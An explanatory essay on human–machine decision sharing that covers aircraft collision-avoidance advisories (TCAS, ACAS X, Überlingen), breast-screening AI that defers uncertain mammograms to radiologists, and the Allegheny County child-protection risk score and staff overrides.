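In FAA simulations based on real encounters, ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65% compared with TCAS II, according to the NTSB report. Some of the gain probably comes from better data, because ACAS X also uses the position and velocity that many aircraft broadcast from their satellite navigation equipment, and checks the broadcasts against transponder replies.

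Airlines had not started using ACAS Xa when the NTSB completed its report in January 2026, although the technical standard dated from 2018. European regulators did not accept the system until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus did not want to install equipment that their customers could not use in Europe. US airlines were also not required to replace TCAS II. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that already have to carry TCAS.

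### Überlingen and the duty to follow the advisory

On 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone while maintenance limited the radar system and the telephone lines. The controller noticed the conflict late and did not tell the Tupolev to descend until 43 seconds before the two aircraft collided.

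Seven seconds later, TCAS II issued coordinated advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the climb advisory, but the crew kept following the controller, who repeated the instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people on board died.

If both crews had followed their advisories, the aircraft would have passed safely. The controller's plan could also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The danger arose because the Boeing's crew followed its advisory while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. The controller did not know about the advisories, because TCAS had coordinated them directly between the aircraft and the Boeing's crew could not report theirs until 13 seconds before the collision.

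Different manuals gave pilots different impressions of whether a controller or TCAS had priority. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made the rule clearer. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to it. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller should not try to change that aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

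TCAS generally has more recent information than the controller. It updates about once a second, while a controller's radar display may take several seconds to show a change, and the controller then needs time to speak. Another reason for the rule is that a pilot who climbs in response to an advisory is relying on the other crew to descend, or at least not to climb. If each crew independently disregarded one advisory in ten, at least one crew would depart from the coordinated plan in 19% of encounters. At one in a hundred, the figure would be about 2%.

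The Überlingen collision also exposed a weakness in TCAS. Both aircraft were descending, but the software did not reverse the Boeing's advisory. Instead, the Boeing's crew received an instruction to descend faster, and the Tupolev's crew later received one to climb faster. A later version, 7.1, improved detection of aircraft that are not following the coordinated plan. Software still needs to handle pilots who do not comply, even when the rules require them to.

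### When a pilot has reason to disagree

The best argument against compulsory compliance is that a pilot may have information that TCAS lacks. A pilot might have the other aircraft in sight and know that its crew is about to turn, or might know that a faulty altimeter is giving TCAS the wrong altitude. Following an advisory could then replace a safe path with an unnecessary manoeuvre, perhaps towards a third aircraft. Compulsory compliance would also make every nuisance advisory more disruptive, because pilots could not ignore it.

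TCAS II sometimes issues nuisance advisories. It can react to an aircraft that is climbing or descending quickly but will level off 1,000 feet away, which is a normal and safe distance. Visual separation also causes nuisance advisories, because the software doesn't allow for the smaller distances that pilots may agree to. According to Homendy, ground receivers recorded about 15 resolution advisories a month within 10 nautical miles of the Washington airport between April 2023 and March 2025. That figure includes all advisories, whether or not the danger was real.

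Resolution advisories occurred about once every two days across all the traffic near a busy airport, which was still much less often than tower conflict alerts. Each one also contained a specific manoeuvre that the system had checked against the other aircraft's position and, where possible, coordinated with that aircraft's equipment. Pilots can follow such an alert without working out a response themselves. A controller who hears only that two aircraft may conflict has to decide which should move, in what direction, and whether other traffic is in the way.

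The Washington collision also shows why a pilot's belief that the other aircraft is in sight is weak grounds for an exception. The helicopter's instructor twice reported seeing the traffic but was probably looking at the wrong airplane. A pilot who makes that mistake feels as confident as one who has identified the right aircraft, so if pilots were allowed to ignore an advisory when they felt sure, they would ignore some of the advisories they most need.

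A needless climb of a few hundred feet usually does little harm, and the pilot can return to the original altitude once the conflict is over. The advisory is therefore partly reversible, like the automated satellite manoeuvres described earlier, although a sharp manoeuvre can injure passengers and other aircraft may be nearby. The rule's exception for danger to the aircraft also covers cases such as a climb that would cause a stall, or a more urgent warning that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It does not allow pilots to refuse merely because they think the advisory is unnecessary.

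Because the worst outcomes come from incompatible manoeuvres, requiring all pilots to follow TCAS is safer than leaving each to decide, provided that false advisories stay fairly rare. A pilot who has correctly identified the other aircraft and understands its intentions may sometimes choose a better path than the one TCAS advises, but neither the other crew nor the controller can check that judgement in the few seconds available.

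Airlines still have to check that pilots comply, because some respond late or too gently and a few manoeuvre in the wrong direction. PSA Airlines, which operated flight 5342, trained its crews to follow resolution advisories even when they conflicted with controllers' instructions. It also reviewed advisories involving its aircraft, but often months later, according to Homendy. Helicopter operators without TCAS might never learn that one of their aircraft had caused an advisory. When one operator near Washington found out, it changed its procedures.

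### Why the jet received no resolution advisory

TCAS II does not issue resolution advisories below about 900 feet above the ground during a descent, or below about 1,100 feet during a climb. It also stops announcing traffic advisories aloud below about 400 feet during a descent. Engineers chose the limits partly because early systems could mistake aircraft waiting on the ground for a collision threat to a landing aircraft. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but the limits remained, according to the NTSB.

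Flight 5342 was at about 450 feet when its crew heard "Traffic, traffic". If the conflict had developed about six seconds later, the plane would have descended far enough for the voice alert to be blocked. The helicopter was close enough to justify a warning, but pilots should not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, so the crew could only look for it. They were making a demanding turn onto the final approach, and the helicopter's lights blended into the city lights.

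The jet's crew could also hear the controller ask the helicopter's pilot whether he had the jet in sight and then approve visual separation. If they were listening, they had some reason to think that the helicopter would avoid them. Pilots who did not know about the altitude limit on TCAS resolution advisories could take comfort from not receiving one. Of five PSA pilots whom NTSB investigators questioned, only one knew what the limit was.

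If TCAS had issued a resolution advisory 15 seconds before the collision and the crew had taken five seconds to respond, a standard climb at 1,500 feet a minute would have put the jet roughly 250 feet above its original descent path by the time it reached the helicopter. Given their training, the crew would probably have followed the advisory, and the NTSB concluded that doing so might have prevented the collision.

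In a simulation of the accident, ACAS Xa gave a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier than TCAS II but still could not issue a resolution advisory, because it currently has the same altitude limits. When investigators changed the software to allow resolution advisories down to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. Equipping the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a helicopter version still in development, reduced the risk by more than 50% even with the jet's limits unchanged, according to Homendy.

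These simulations covered the circumstances of one accident, in which an advisory was clearly useful, and did not count how many normal landings a lower limit would interrupt. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near the Washington airport came within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. Most of those encounters would not necessarily have caused an advisory, but they show how often normal traffic came close to the kind of situation the system is designed to detect.

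A false advisory also causes more problems near the ground, because the pilot cannot safely descend much further and climbing usually means abandoning the landing and rejoining the traffic for another attempt. Pilots practise this manoeuvre and can perform it safely, but several unnecessary ones at a busy airport could create new conflicts. The designers could set a different threshold for aircraft that are about to land, or limit their advisories to climbing or levelling off.

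The NTSB has asked the FAA to evaluate lower altitude limits for both traffic and resolution advisories in ACAS Xa. If they prove safe, it wants the FAA to require the revised system on all aircraft that must now carry TCAS. According to The Air Current, the FAA has said it will update the standards for collision avoidance systems and may revise the altitude limits, but it will not commit to requiring ACAS X until it has worked through those standards with the industry. Until the limits change, pilots in the last few hundred feet before landing will have to decide for themselves how to respond to a traffic advisory.

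## Breast-screening AI that leaves uncertain scans to radiologists

Breast-screening programmes invite women without symptoms for a mammogram (a breast X-ray) every one to three years. AI software can score each mammogram for signs of cancer. Waiting will not change that score, but a radiologist who is unsure about a borderline scan can get another opinion or call the woman back for more tests. A programme can also decide in advance which scores the software may act on and which it should leave to people.

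### Second readers and recalls

In Germany, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound or MRI, and some women then have a biopsy. In the UK, the second reader can see the first reader's opinion, and a third may settle the case, a step called arbitration. Most US clinics use a single reader.

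A second reader catches fewer extra cancers than one might expect. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) analysed records from two English screening centres, where the first reader flagged 62.7% of the women who had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. A second reader and arbitration raised that to 67.6%. If the two readers' mistakes had been independent and every flag had led to a recall, the figure would have been about 86%. It was lower because readers tend to miss the same cancers, some of which may not be visible, and arbitration rejects some correct suspicions. The second reader and arbitration had a bigger effect on false alarms, which fell from 7.2% to 3.9% of women without cancer.

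A recall is partly reversible, because a woman whose tests are clear goes back to routine screening. But it causes anxiety, takes staff time, and can lead to an invasive procedure. In the German study described below, radiologists recalled 19,330 of 461,818 women, and 2,881 of the women screened had cancer. About 85% of the recalls were therefore false alarms, and roughly 1,950 women without cancer were recommended a biopsy. A recall can also lead to overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have caused harm, and surgery for such a cancer can't be reversed.

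The tests after a recall can also be wrong. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women*, a Dutch study, identifies women whose first recall ended in an all-clear and whose next screening led to a diagnosis of cancer in the same spot. The mistaken all-clear delayed their diagnosis by at least two years.

### PRAIM: verdicts on the clearest scans only

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, the largest test of software that leaves uncertain scans unclassified, which took place at 12 German screening sites. The software, Vara MG, gives each examination a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Its developers used past German scans to set two thresholds, so that it would label about 60% of examinations "normal" and treat about 1.5% as highly suspicious. It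 does not classify the rest. The scores between the thresholds form a deferral band, which puts Chow's reject option into practice. In PRAIM, radiologists still read every scan, including those labelled "normal".

The software has a "safety net" for scans it rates as highly suspicious. The radiologist first reads the scan without help. If they call it normal, the software marks the suspicious area and prompts them to reconsider. They can accept the warning or override it. Showing the warning only after the radiologist has made a judgement reduces the risk of automation bias.

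Radiologists can, by contrast, see the "normal" label in their list of scans before they start reading. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with that label, 30 seconds on scans with no verdict and 99 seconds on scans in the safety net. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the label may reduce recalls through automation bias. The same bias could also make a radiologist miss a cancer.

PRAIM ran from July 2021 to February 2023 with 119 radiologists, who chose for each scan whether to use the software. A scan counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the software. The table gives the results before and after statistical adjustment.

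| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Positive predictive value of recall, as counted | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| Positive predictive value of recall, adjusted | 17.9% | 14.9% |

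The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists read the "normal" scans in the new software and then read the others in their old program, which had a better zoom and made consensus conferences easier. This switching left the comparison group with a disproportionate number of cancers. The researchers dropped their original analysis and reweighted the data to balance the share of "normal" scans in the two groups, giving most weight to teams of readers who used both programs.

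After adjustment, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers detected (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Detection was also higher without adjustment, but recalls changed direction, from 16% more before adjustment to 2.5% fewer after it. Perhaps the radiologists who used the software most would have recalled more women anyway. The researchers ran the same analysis on a sham intervention and found a difference of only 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the confidence interval of −9.9% to 11.6% doesn't rule out a moderate bias. Some of the researchers were employed by Vara, the company that sells the software.

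### What happened after each warning

The study did not use random assignment, but its counts of what followed each warning do not depend on comparing the two groups. In the AI group, 3,959 scans scored above the safety-net threshold, and the warning appeared on the 2,233 that a radiologist using the software had called normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 warnings, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. So 38% of these recalls found cancer, compared with about 15% of recalls overall.

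The 204 cancers come to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0 between the groups. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may slightly overstate the software's benefit, because the other reader could have flagged some of the same scans. A radiologist who knows that a warning will follow a mistake may also read less carefully the first time. That effect would not show up in a count of warnings, but a randomised trial would include it in the result.

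Radiologists overrode the other 1,156 warnings, and the PRAIM study does not show how many of those women had cancer. Many of the overrides were probably right. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study, covers 129,385 examinations with 947 cancers, including those found between screenings. Even if all 947 had scored in the top 5%, about 85% of the top-scoring scans would have had no cancer diagnosis. But in PRAIM, cancer was found after 19% of the warnings that radiologists accepted. If the rate among the overridden warnings were only a tenth of that, about 22 of those women would have had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check for missed cancers after two to three years.

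More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The adjusted DCIS rate was 1.4 per 1,000 with the software and 0.8 without it. The invasive cancer rates were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Some DCIS cases would have become dangerous, so finding them early would help, but others are likely overdiagnosis.

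### MASAI: a second reader for the highest scores

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard double reading or to reading with the AI program Transpara, which scores each scan from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. AI-supported reading cut the number of readings by 44%, which implies that roughly one scan in eight in that group had a second reader.

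Sending the highest-scoring scans to an extra reader provides help with uncertain cases. Even most of these scans have no cancer, as the Norwegian figures show, so they are the ones on which the decision to recall is hardest. A low score is usually so far below the recall threshold that a second opinion would not change the decision.

Cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, or by 29%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an early analysis of 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with the software and 2.0% without it. In each group, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

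The final results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 and 93 cases. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces them, although the news site ecancer described a 12% reduction. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did so by a small margin.

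Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Most of the increase came from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 at screening, as interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Sensitivity counts cancers that would never have caused harm the same as deadly ones, so it cannot show on its own how many women benefited.

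The expert panel thinks most of the extra cancers needed treatment, because they were mainly small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, though slow-growing cancers that never needed treatment can have the same features. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). If the software is finding dangerous cancers early, the next screening should find fewer of them, but MASAI's published results don't cover that screening.

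A software update can change which scans such a rule sends to a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian scans. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers, so more than half of these would have had only one reader under MASAI's rule.

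The software can also serve as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which scans with a high enough AI score went to the consensus conference even if both radiologists had called them normal. A group therefore had to look at each of these scans, whereas a PRAIM radiologist could dismiss a warning alone. This approach gives the conference a longer list of cases, most of them false alarms.

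### CoDoC: learning where the band should lie

PRAIM's developers chose how many scans should fall outside the deferral band. Dvijotham and colleagues, most of them at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, instead built CoDoC, a program that learns the band from past cases. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023. CoDoC uses three facts about each past case: the AI's score, the radiologists' decision, and whether the woman had cancer. It doesn't use the mammogram itself.

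Suppose the AI calls every scan below a cutoff normal. If people take over the scans with a particular score below it, they will catch some cancers that the AI would have missed, but they will also recall some healthy women. CoDoC hands those scans over if

λ × (share of all cancers gained) > (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy women wrongly recalled)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. Say that scores around 30 include 2% of all cancers, of which radiologists catch half, and 3% of all healthy women, of whom radiologists recall one in 20. The gain is 1% of cancers and the loss is 0.15% of healthy women, so with λ at 0.5 these scans go to people. Above the cutoff the comparison is reversed, because the AI would recall everyone and people help by clearing healthy women.

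Cancers are rare, so only a few past cases may have scores near any given value. One US dataset had just 26 cancers for training the program. With so few, many different bands perform equally well on past data but differently on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. This made almost no difference with the large British dataset but improved results with the small American one.

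In a simulation on the English records that sent uncertain scans to double reading, CoDoC matched the radiologists' cancer detection while cutting recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and readings per scan from 2.1 to 0.7. The simulation did not change any patient's care, so it could not show how radiologists would behave if most of the easy scans were removed from their lists.

The researchers also tried CoDoC on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, using five commercial programs that check for signs of tuberculosis. It improved three of them. For the other two, the researchers let CoDoC use as many as ten separate bands and trained it on the test cases, which should have made its results look better than they were. It still gained almost nothing, because those two programs did so much better than the radiologists that handing cases to them helped in hardly any range of scores.

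### A wider band with more errors

The invented figures below show how this can happen within a single system. The software scores 10,000 scans from 0 to 100 and marks those above 50 as suspicious. For simplicity, a missed cancer and a false alarm each count as one error.

| Scores sent to people | Scans people read | Software's errors | People's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 240 | 0 | 240 |
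| 45 to 55 | 1,000 | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| 35 to 65 | 3,000 | 60 | 130 | 190 |
| 20 to 80 | 6,000 | 15 | 190 | 205 |
| All | 10,000 | 0 | 250 | 250 |

The total number of errors is lowest with the band from 35 to 65. Sending the first 1,000 scans to radiologists avoids 40 errors, or one for every 25 readings. Sending the next 2,000 avoids only ten, or one for every 200 readings, and sending the 3,000 after that adds 15 errors because radiologists do worse on them than the software would have. A hospital that looked only at the software's errors could conclude that widening the band is always safer, because those errors fall each time the band widens.

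If people made 100 errors on the scans scored 45 to 55, the same number as the software, the narrow band would add 1,000 human readings without reducing the number of errors. The band helps only if people make fewer errors on borderline scans than the software does, though they may still make many.

### How well people read the uncertain scans

In a Dutch study, Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested this approach on 41,469 past examinations. Their software estimated the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. It decided a case alone only when the uncertainty was low; otherwise, two radiologists read the scan. The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the probability for the most suspicious area, which is highest when that probability is 50% and falls as it approaches 0% or 100%. Referring scans with high entropy to radiologists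 is in effect a deferral band applied to one part of the image.

According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), 61.9% of the scans went to radiologists. Cancer detection was 6.6 per 1,000, against 6.7 with standard double reading, and recalls were 23.6 per 1,000, against 23.9. The software's AUC, which measures how well it separates women with cancer from women without, was 0.96 on the scans it was certain about and 0.87 on the others.

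In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain scans. But they still found more of the cancers in that group than the software did at the same specificity. On the certain scans, the software detected 85.4% of cancers and the radiologists 88.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. So the condition held in this study, which used two experienced readers per scan and software that an academic team had built in-house.

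A study from Tehran reverses the arrangement and gives the software the cases that people find uncertain. Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, asked four radiologists with two to five years' experience in mammography to read 300 cases each. The radiologists marked about 14% of their readings as uncertain. When the software decided those cases, specificity rose from 87.3% to 91.1%. Sensitivity rose from 67.3% to 70.5%, which was not statistically significant. (The abstract credits the 91.1% to a different rule, but the paper's detailed results and recall rates fit this one.)

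For these readers, handing uncertain scans to the software worked better than keeping them. This is compatible with the Dutch result because the readers were much less experienced, and the researchers had left out cases that expert radiologists classed as "probably benign", a category for findings that need an early follow-up. One in five of the cases had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 women in a normal screening programme. For the same borderline score, a clinic with junior staff could reasonably rely on the software, while a hospital with two specialists per scan could reasonably leave the decision to them.

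The right band also depends on local patients and equipment. In a British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer set a separate threshold for each of two centres before the test began, using 10,000 past cases from each.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

Outside the band, the saving comes from having nobody read the scans. PRAIM suggests this would miss few cancers. In the AI group, radiologists read 154,891 scans that the software had labelled "normal". They recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had read the "normal" scans, the software's advantage in cancer detection fell from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls were 15% lower than with standard double reading.

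Recalls have looked less favourable in actual use than in PRAIM's calculation. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) reports on a study published in March 2026 in which radiologists read only about a third of the scans. Cancer detection rose by 15%, as the calculation would suggest, but recalls also rose by nearly 15%. The programmes differ in many ways, but radiologists who know that the software has already removed the low-risk scans may also be quicker to suspect the rest. A recalculation of old decisions cannot include that reaction.

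Letting the software recall women without a radiologist is harder to justify. In the Dutch simulation, it would have made 19% of recalls by itself. Verboom noted that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggested that radiologists could review the software's recalls as well as the uncertain scans. This would take little time, because few scans lead to recalls, and it could spare some healthy women follow-up tests.

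A person who reviews only recalls will never see a cancer that the software has confidently called normal. The Dutch simulation had one such case among the cancers found at screening, in a 52-year-old woman. The first radiologist had also called her scan normal, and she was recalled only because the second reader was suspicious and the case went to arbitration. Without those readers, a programme would probably learn of such a cancer only when symptoms appeared or at the next screening. It would need complete records of interval cancers to notice a pattern of missed cases, but *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, another British study, found that local screening databases can lack some of these cancers.

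## A child-protection risk score and the staff who could override it

Child-protection hotlines in the United States receive more than four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and agencies cannot investigate them all. Since August 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. If the score is above a cutoff, the default is to investigate, and staff need a supervisor's approval to override it. During the first 17 months, a software fault gave staff many wrong scores, which let researchers check whether staff followed the score when it was wrong.

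### How the Allegheny tool works

Pennsylvania law requires Allegheny County to investigate reports of abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, staff decide whether to investigate, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool informs their decision. The tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

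The estimate comes from county records on everyone named in the report, including earlier contact with child protection, the courts and the jail. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, note that the tool does not use race as an input. It converts each child's probability into a score from 1 to 20, and staff see only the highest score in the household.

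Under the rules the county described in 2024, the default is to investigate a report that scores 18 to 20 if at least one child is under 16, and not to investigate one that scores 1 to 12 if every child is at least 7. For any other report, staff see the score but have no default. Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they do so regularly. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

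When a default applies, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" instead of the score, so staff cannot tell a borderline 18 from a 20.

The tool was still in use in 2026. The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the tool supports professional judgement rather than replacing it. The federal government has also started to promote such tools. The think tank FREOPP describes a March 2026 federal issue brief on using them to improve child safety. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an investigation critical of the tools, reports that a federal grant programme offered state, territorial and tribal agencies up to $600,000 each to try them. It also reports that the Allegheny tool has been under a federal disability-discrimination inquiry since 2022, with no public findings so far.

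### What staff did with wrong scores

After the tool launched, some of its database queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could look like one with none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated each score with the correct inputs and compared it with the score staff had seen. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 reports.

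Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The two rates would have been the same if staff had simply followed the displayed score. The investigators' findings suggest that staff had good reason to treat the reports differently, because more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

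Staff also took the tool into account. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have scored high enough for the default, and afterwards they investigated 71% of the reports that did. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many reports as it has staff for. Investigating one family therefore usually means not investigating another.

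### Wrong scores at the cutoff

At the time, the tool flagged a report for "mandatory" investigation if any child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal. Staff investigated 66% of flagged reports. They investigated 57% of the reports flagged by mistake, where the correct score was below 18.

The nine-point difference suggests that staff spotted some of the wrong flags, but only 41 reports were wrongly flagged, according to a longer analysis by the same three researchers under the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). With so few reports, the 95% confidence interval around 57% runs from about 42% to 72%, so the true rate could easily be the same as for all flagged reports.

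The longer analysis also compares the wrongly flagged reports with similar unflagged reports. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the wrongly flagged reports, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. The difference in the odds of an investigation had a p-value of 0.02, above the researchers' cutoff of 0.01. They read the results as a hint of automation bias. Staff may have given wrong flags too much weight, though less than they gave correct ones.

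Missing flags were far more common. The researchers counted 1,958 reports that should have had a flag but did not, and 891 that were correctly flagged, so the fault hid about 69% of the flags staff should have seen. Staff investigated both groups at about the same rate. In the 2020 analysis, this held even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

This is the study's best evidence that people can make up for a faulty score, but it is weakened by the fact that most of the errors were mild. Only about 10% of cases were off by more than five points, so many staff who should have seen a flag still saw a high number. A 16 shown instead of a 19 would not trigger the default, but staff could still see that the risk was high.

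### Whether people add something near the cutoff

De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff did well because they could still hear the caller's account and open the county's records, where the family's correct history remained. Many had also made these decisions for years without a score. The researchers caution that newer staff, who have only worked with the tool, might not do as well.

The errors were not random, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Other facts about a case partly predicted the size of its error. Among reports with the same correct score, those with an underestimated score were more likely to lead to services, so they were probably riskier than the correct score suggested. Staff noticed something about these families that the score did not reflect, but it may have been obvious from the call.

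The "correct" scores are also imperfect, because the researchers calculated them later, after some of the information had changed, such as who the suspected perpetrator was. An investigation could itself cause such a change, making some investigated families' original scores look too low. This would exaggerate how well staff corrected the tool, though the researchers expect the effect to be small.

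A bigger problem is that the county cannot know what an investigation would have found unless it carries one out. Suppose staff override 34 flags out of 100. The researchers can see how many of the other 66 families needed services, but the 34 might have needed them just as often. Later reports reveal some mistaken overrides, but not those involving children whom nobody reports again. The study shows that staff did not follow the tool blindly, but not that their overrides were right.

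The study also tests only one kind of human contribution, because the tool's inputs were wrong and staff could see the right ones elsewhere. A borderline score is usually uncertain because even accurate records do not settle whether the child is in danger. Better access to those records would not help, so staff would have to learn something from the caller that the records lack. The study cannot separate that skill from the ability to notice missing history.

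### Comparing families on either side of a cutoff

Researchers can measure a flag's effect by comparing cases just above and just below the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a tool flags every family with an estimated risk of 30% or more. Families at 29.9% and 30.1% are practically alike, but only the second group gets a flag. If staff investigate 50% of families just below the cutoff and 70% just above it, the flag caused the 20-point jump, because nothing else changes sharply there. If staff relied only on the facts of each case, the rate would rise smoothly through the cutoff.

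Fogliato and colleagues describe this as a common way to study risk scores and cite a 2018 study of judges by Cowgill. It works when the underlying score is continuous and the user sees a rounded category. They decided against it for Allegheny because many of the tool's inputs change in steps rather than gradually. One earlier report of neglect might move a family from well below the cutoff to well above it, so families on the two sides could differ in ways that matter.

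The method also fails if staff can influence which side of the cutoff a family falls on. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises interviews in which staff described rerunning the tool with slightly different data to work out how it calculated the score. Doing this could also move a borderline family over the cutoff. If staff did that mostly for families who worried them, families just above the cutoff would be riskier to begin with than those just below it.

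Another approach is to look for similar cases that received different recommendations by mistake. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study by Bushway and others of sentencing in Maryland, where people had miscalculated recommended sentences. Judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. So people may correct errors in one direction and accept them in the other, and an average override rate would not show the difference.

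In the Allegheny data, there is something like a jump at the cutoff. After the launch, the odds of an investigation roughly tripled for reports that qualified for a flag, relative to other reports, while each additional point on the scale had about as much influence as before. Most of the qualifying reports never displayed the flag, even though the pattern looks like the effect of a label. The high scores may have had the same effect, or the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to a family's history, as the researchers suggest.

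Even a clean jump in investigations at the cutoff would show only how much weight staff give the flag. A researcher would have to compare what later happens to children on each side of the cutoff to find out whether staff give it too much. If families just above the cutoff had many more investigations and their children were no safer, the flag would be causing needless investigations near the cutoff. It could still be useful for families with much higher scores.

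Staff may give almost no weight to a score near the middle of the scale. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the tool relied too much on old data and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. Allegheny's cutoff for a default investigation is near the top of its scale, so staff there probably take borderline scores seriously.

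### Overrides and the racial gap

About half of the neglect reports in Allegheny County involve a Black child, though only 13.5% of the population is Black. Carnegie Mellon University research reported by the AP found that, in its first years, the tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for a "mandatory" investigation. Staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time.

Fogliato and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen only those with the highest scores. The table compares those results with what staff did.

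| | Investigated, Black child involved | Investigated, other reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

By this measure, the gap was smaller with staff making the decisions than it would have been if the tool had decided alone, but about the same as before the tool was introduced. Staff kept the gap smaller than the tool would have by also considering facts outside the score, and they were not noticeably more willing to follow the score for one group than for the other. Overrides can also widen a gap. A study by Albright found that this happened in Kentucky, where judges receive a risk assessment before setting bail, because they overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants.

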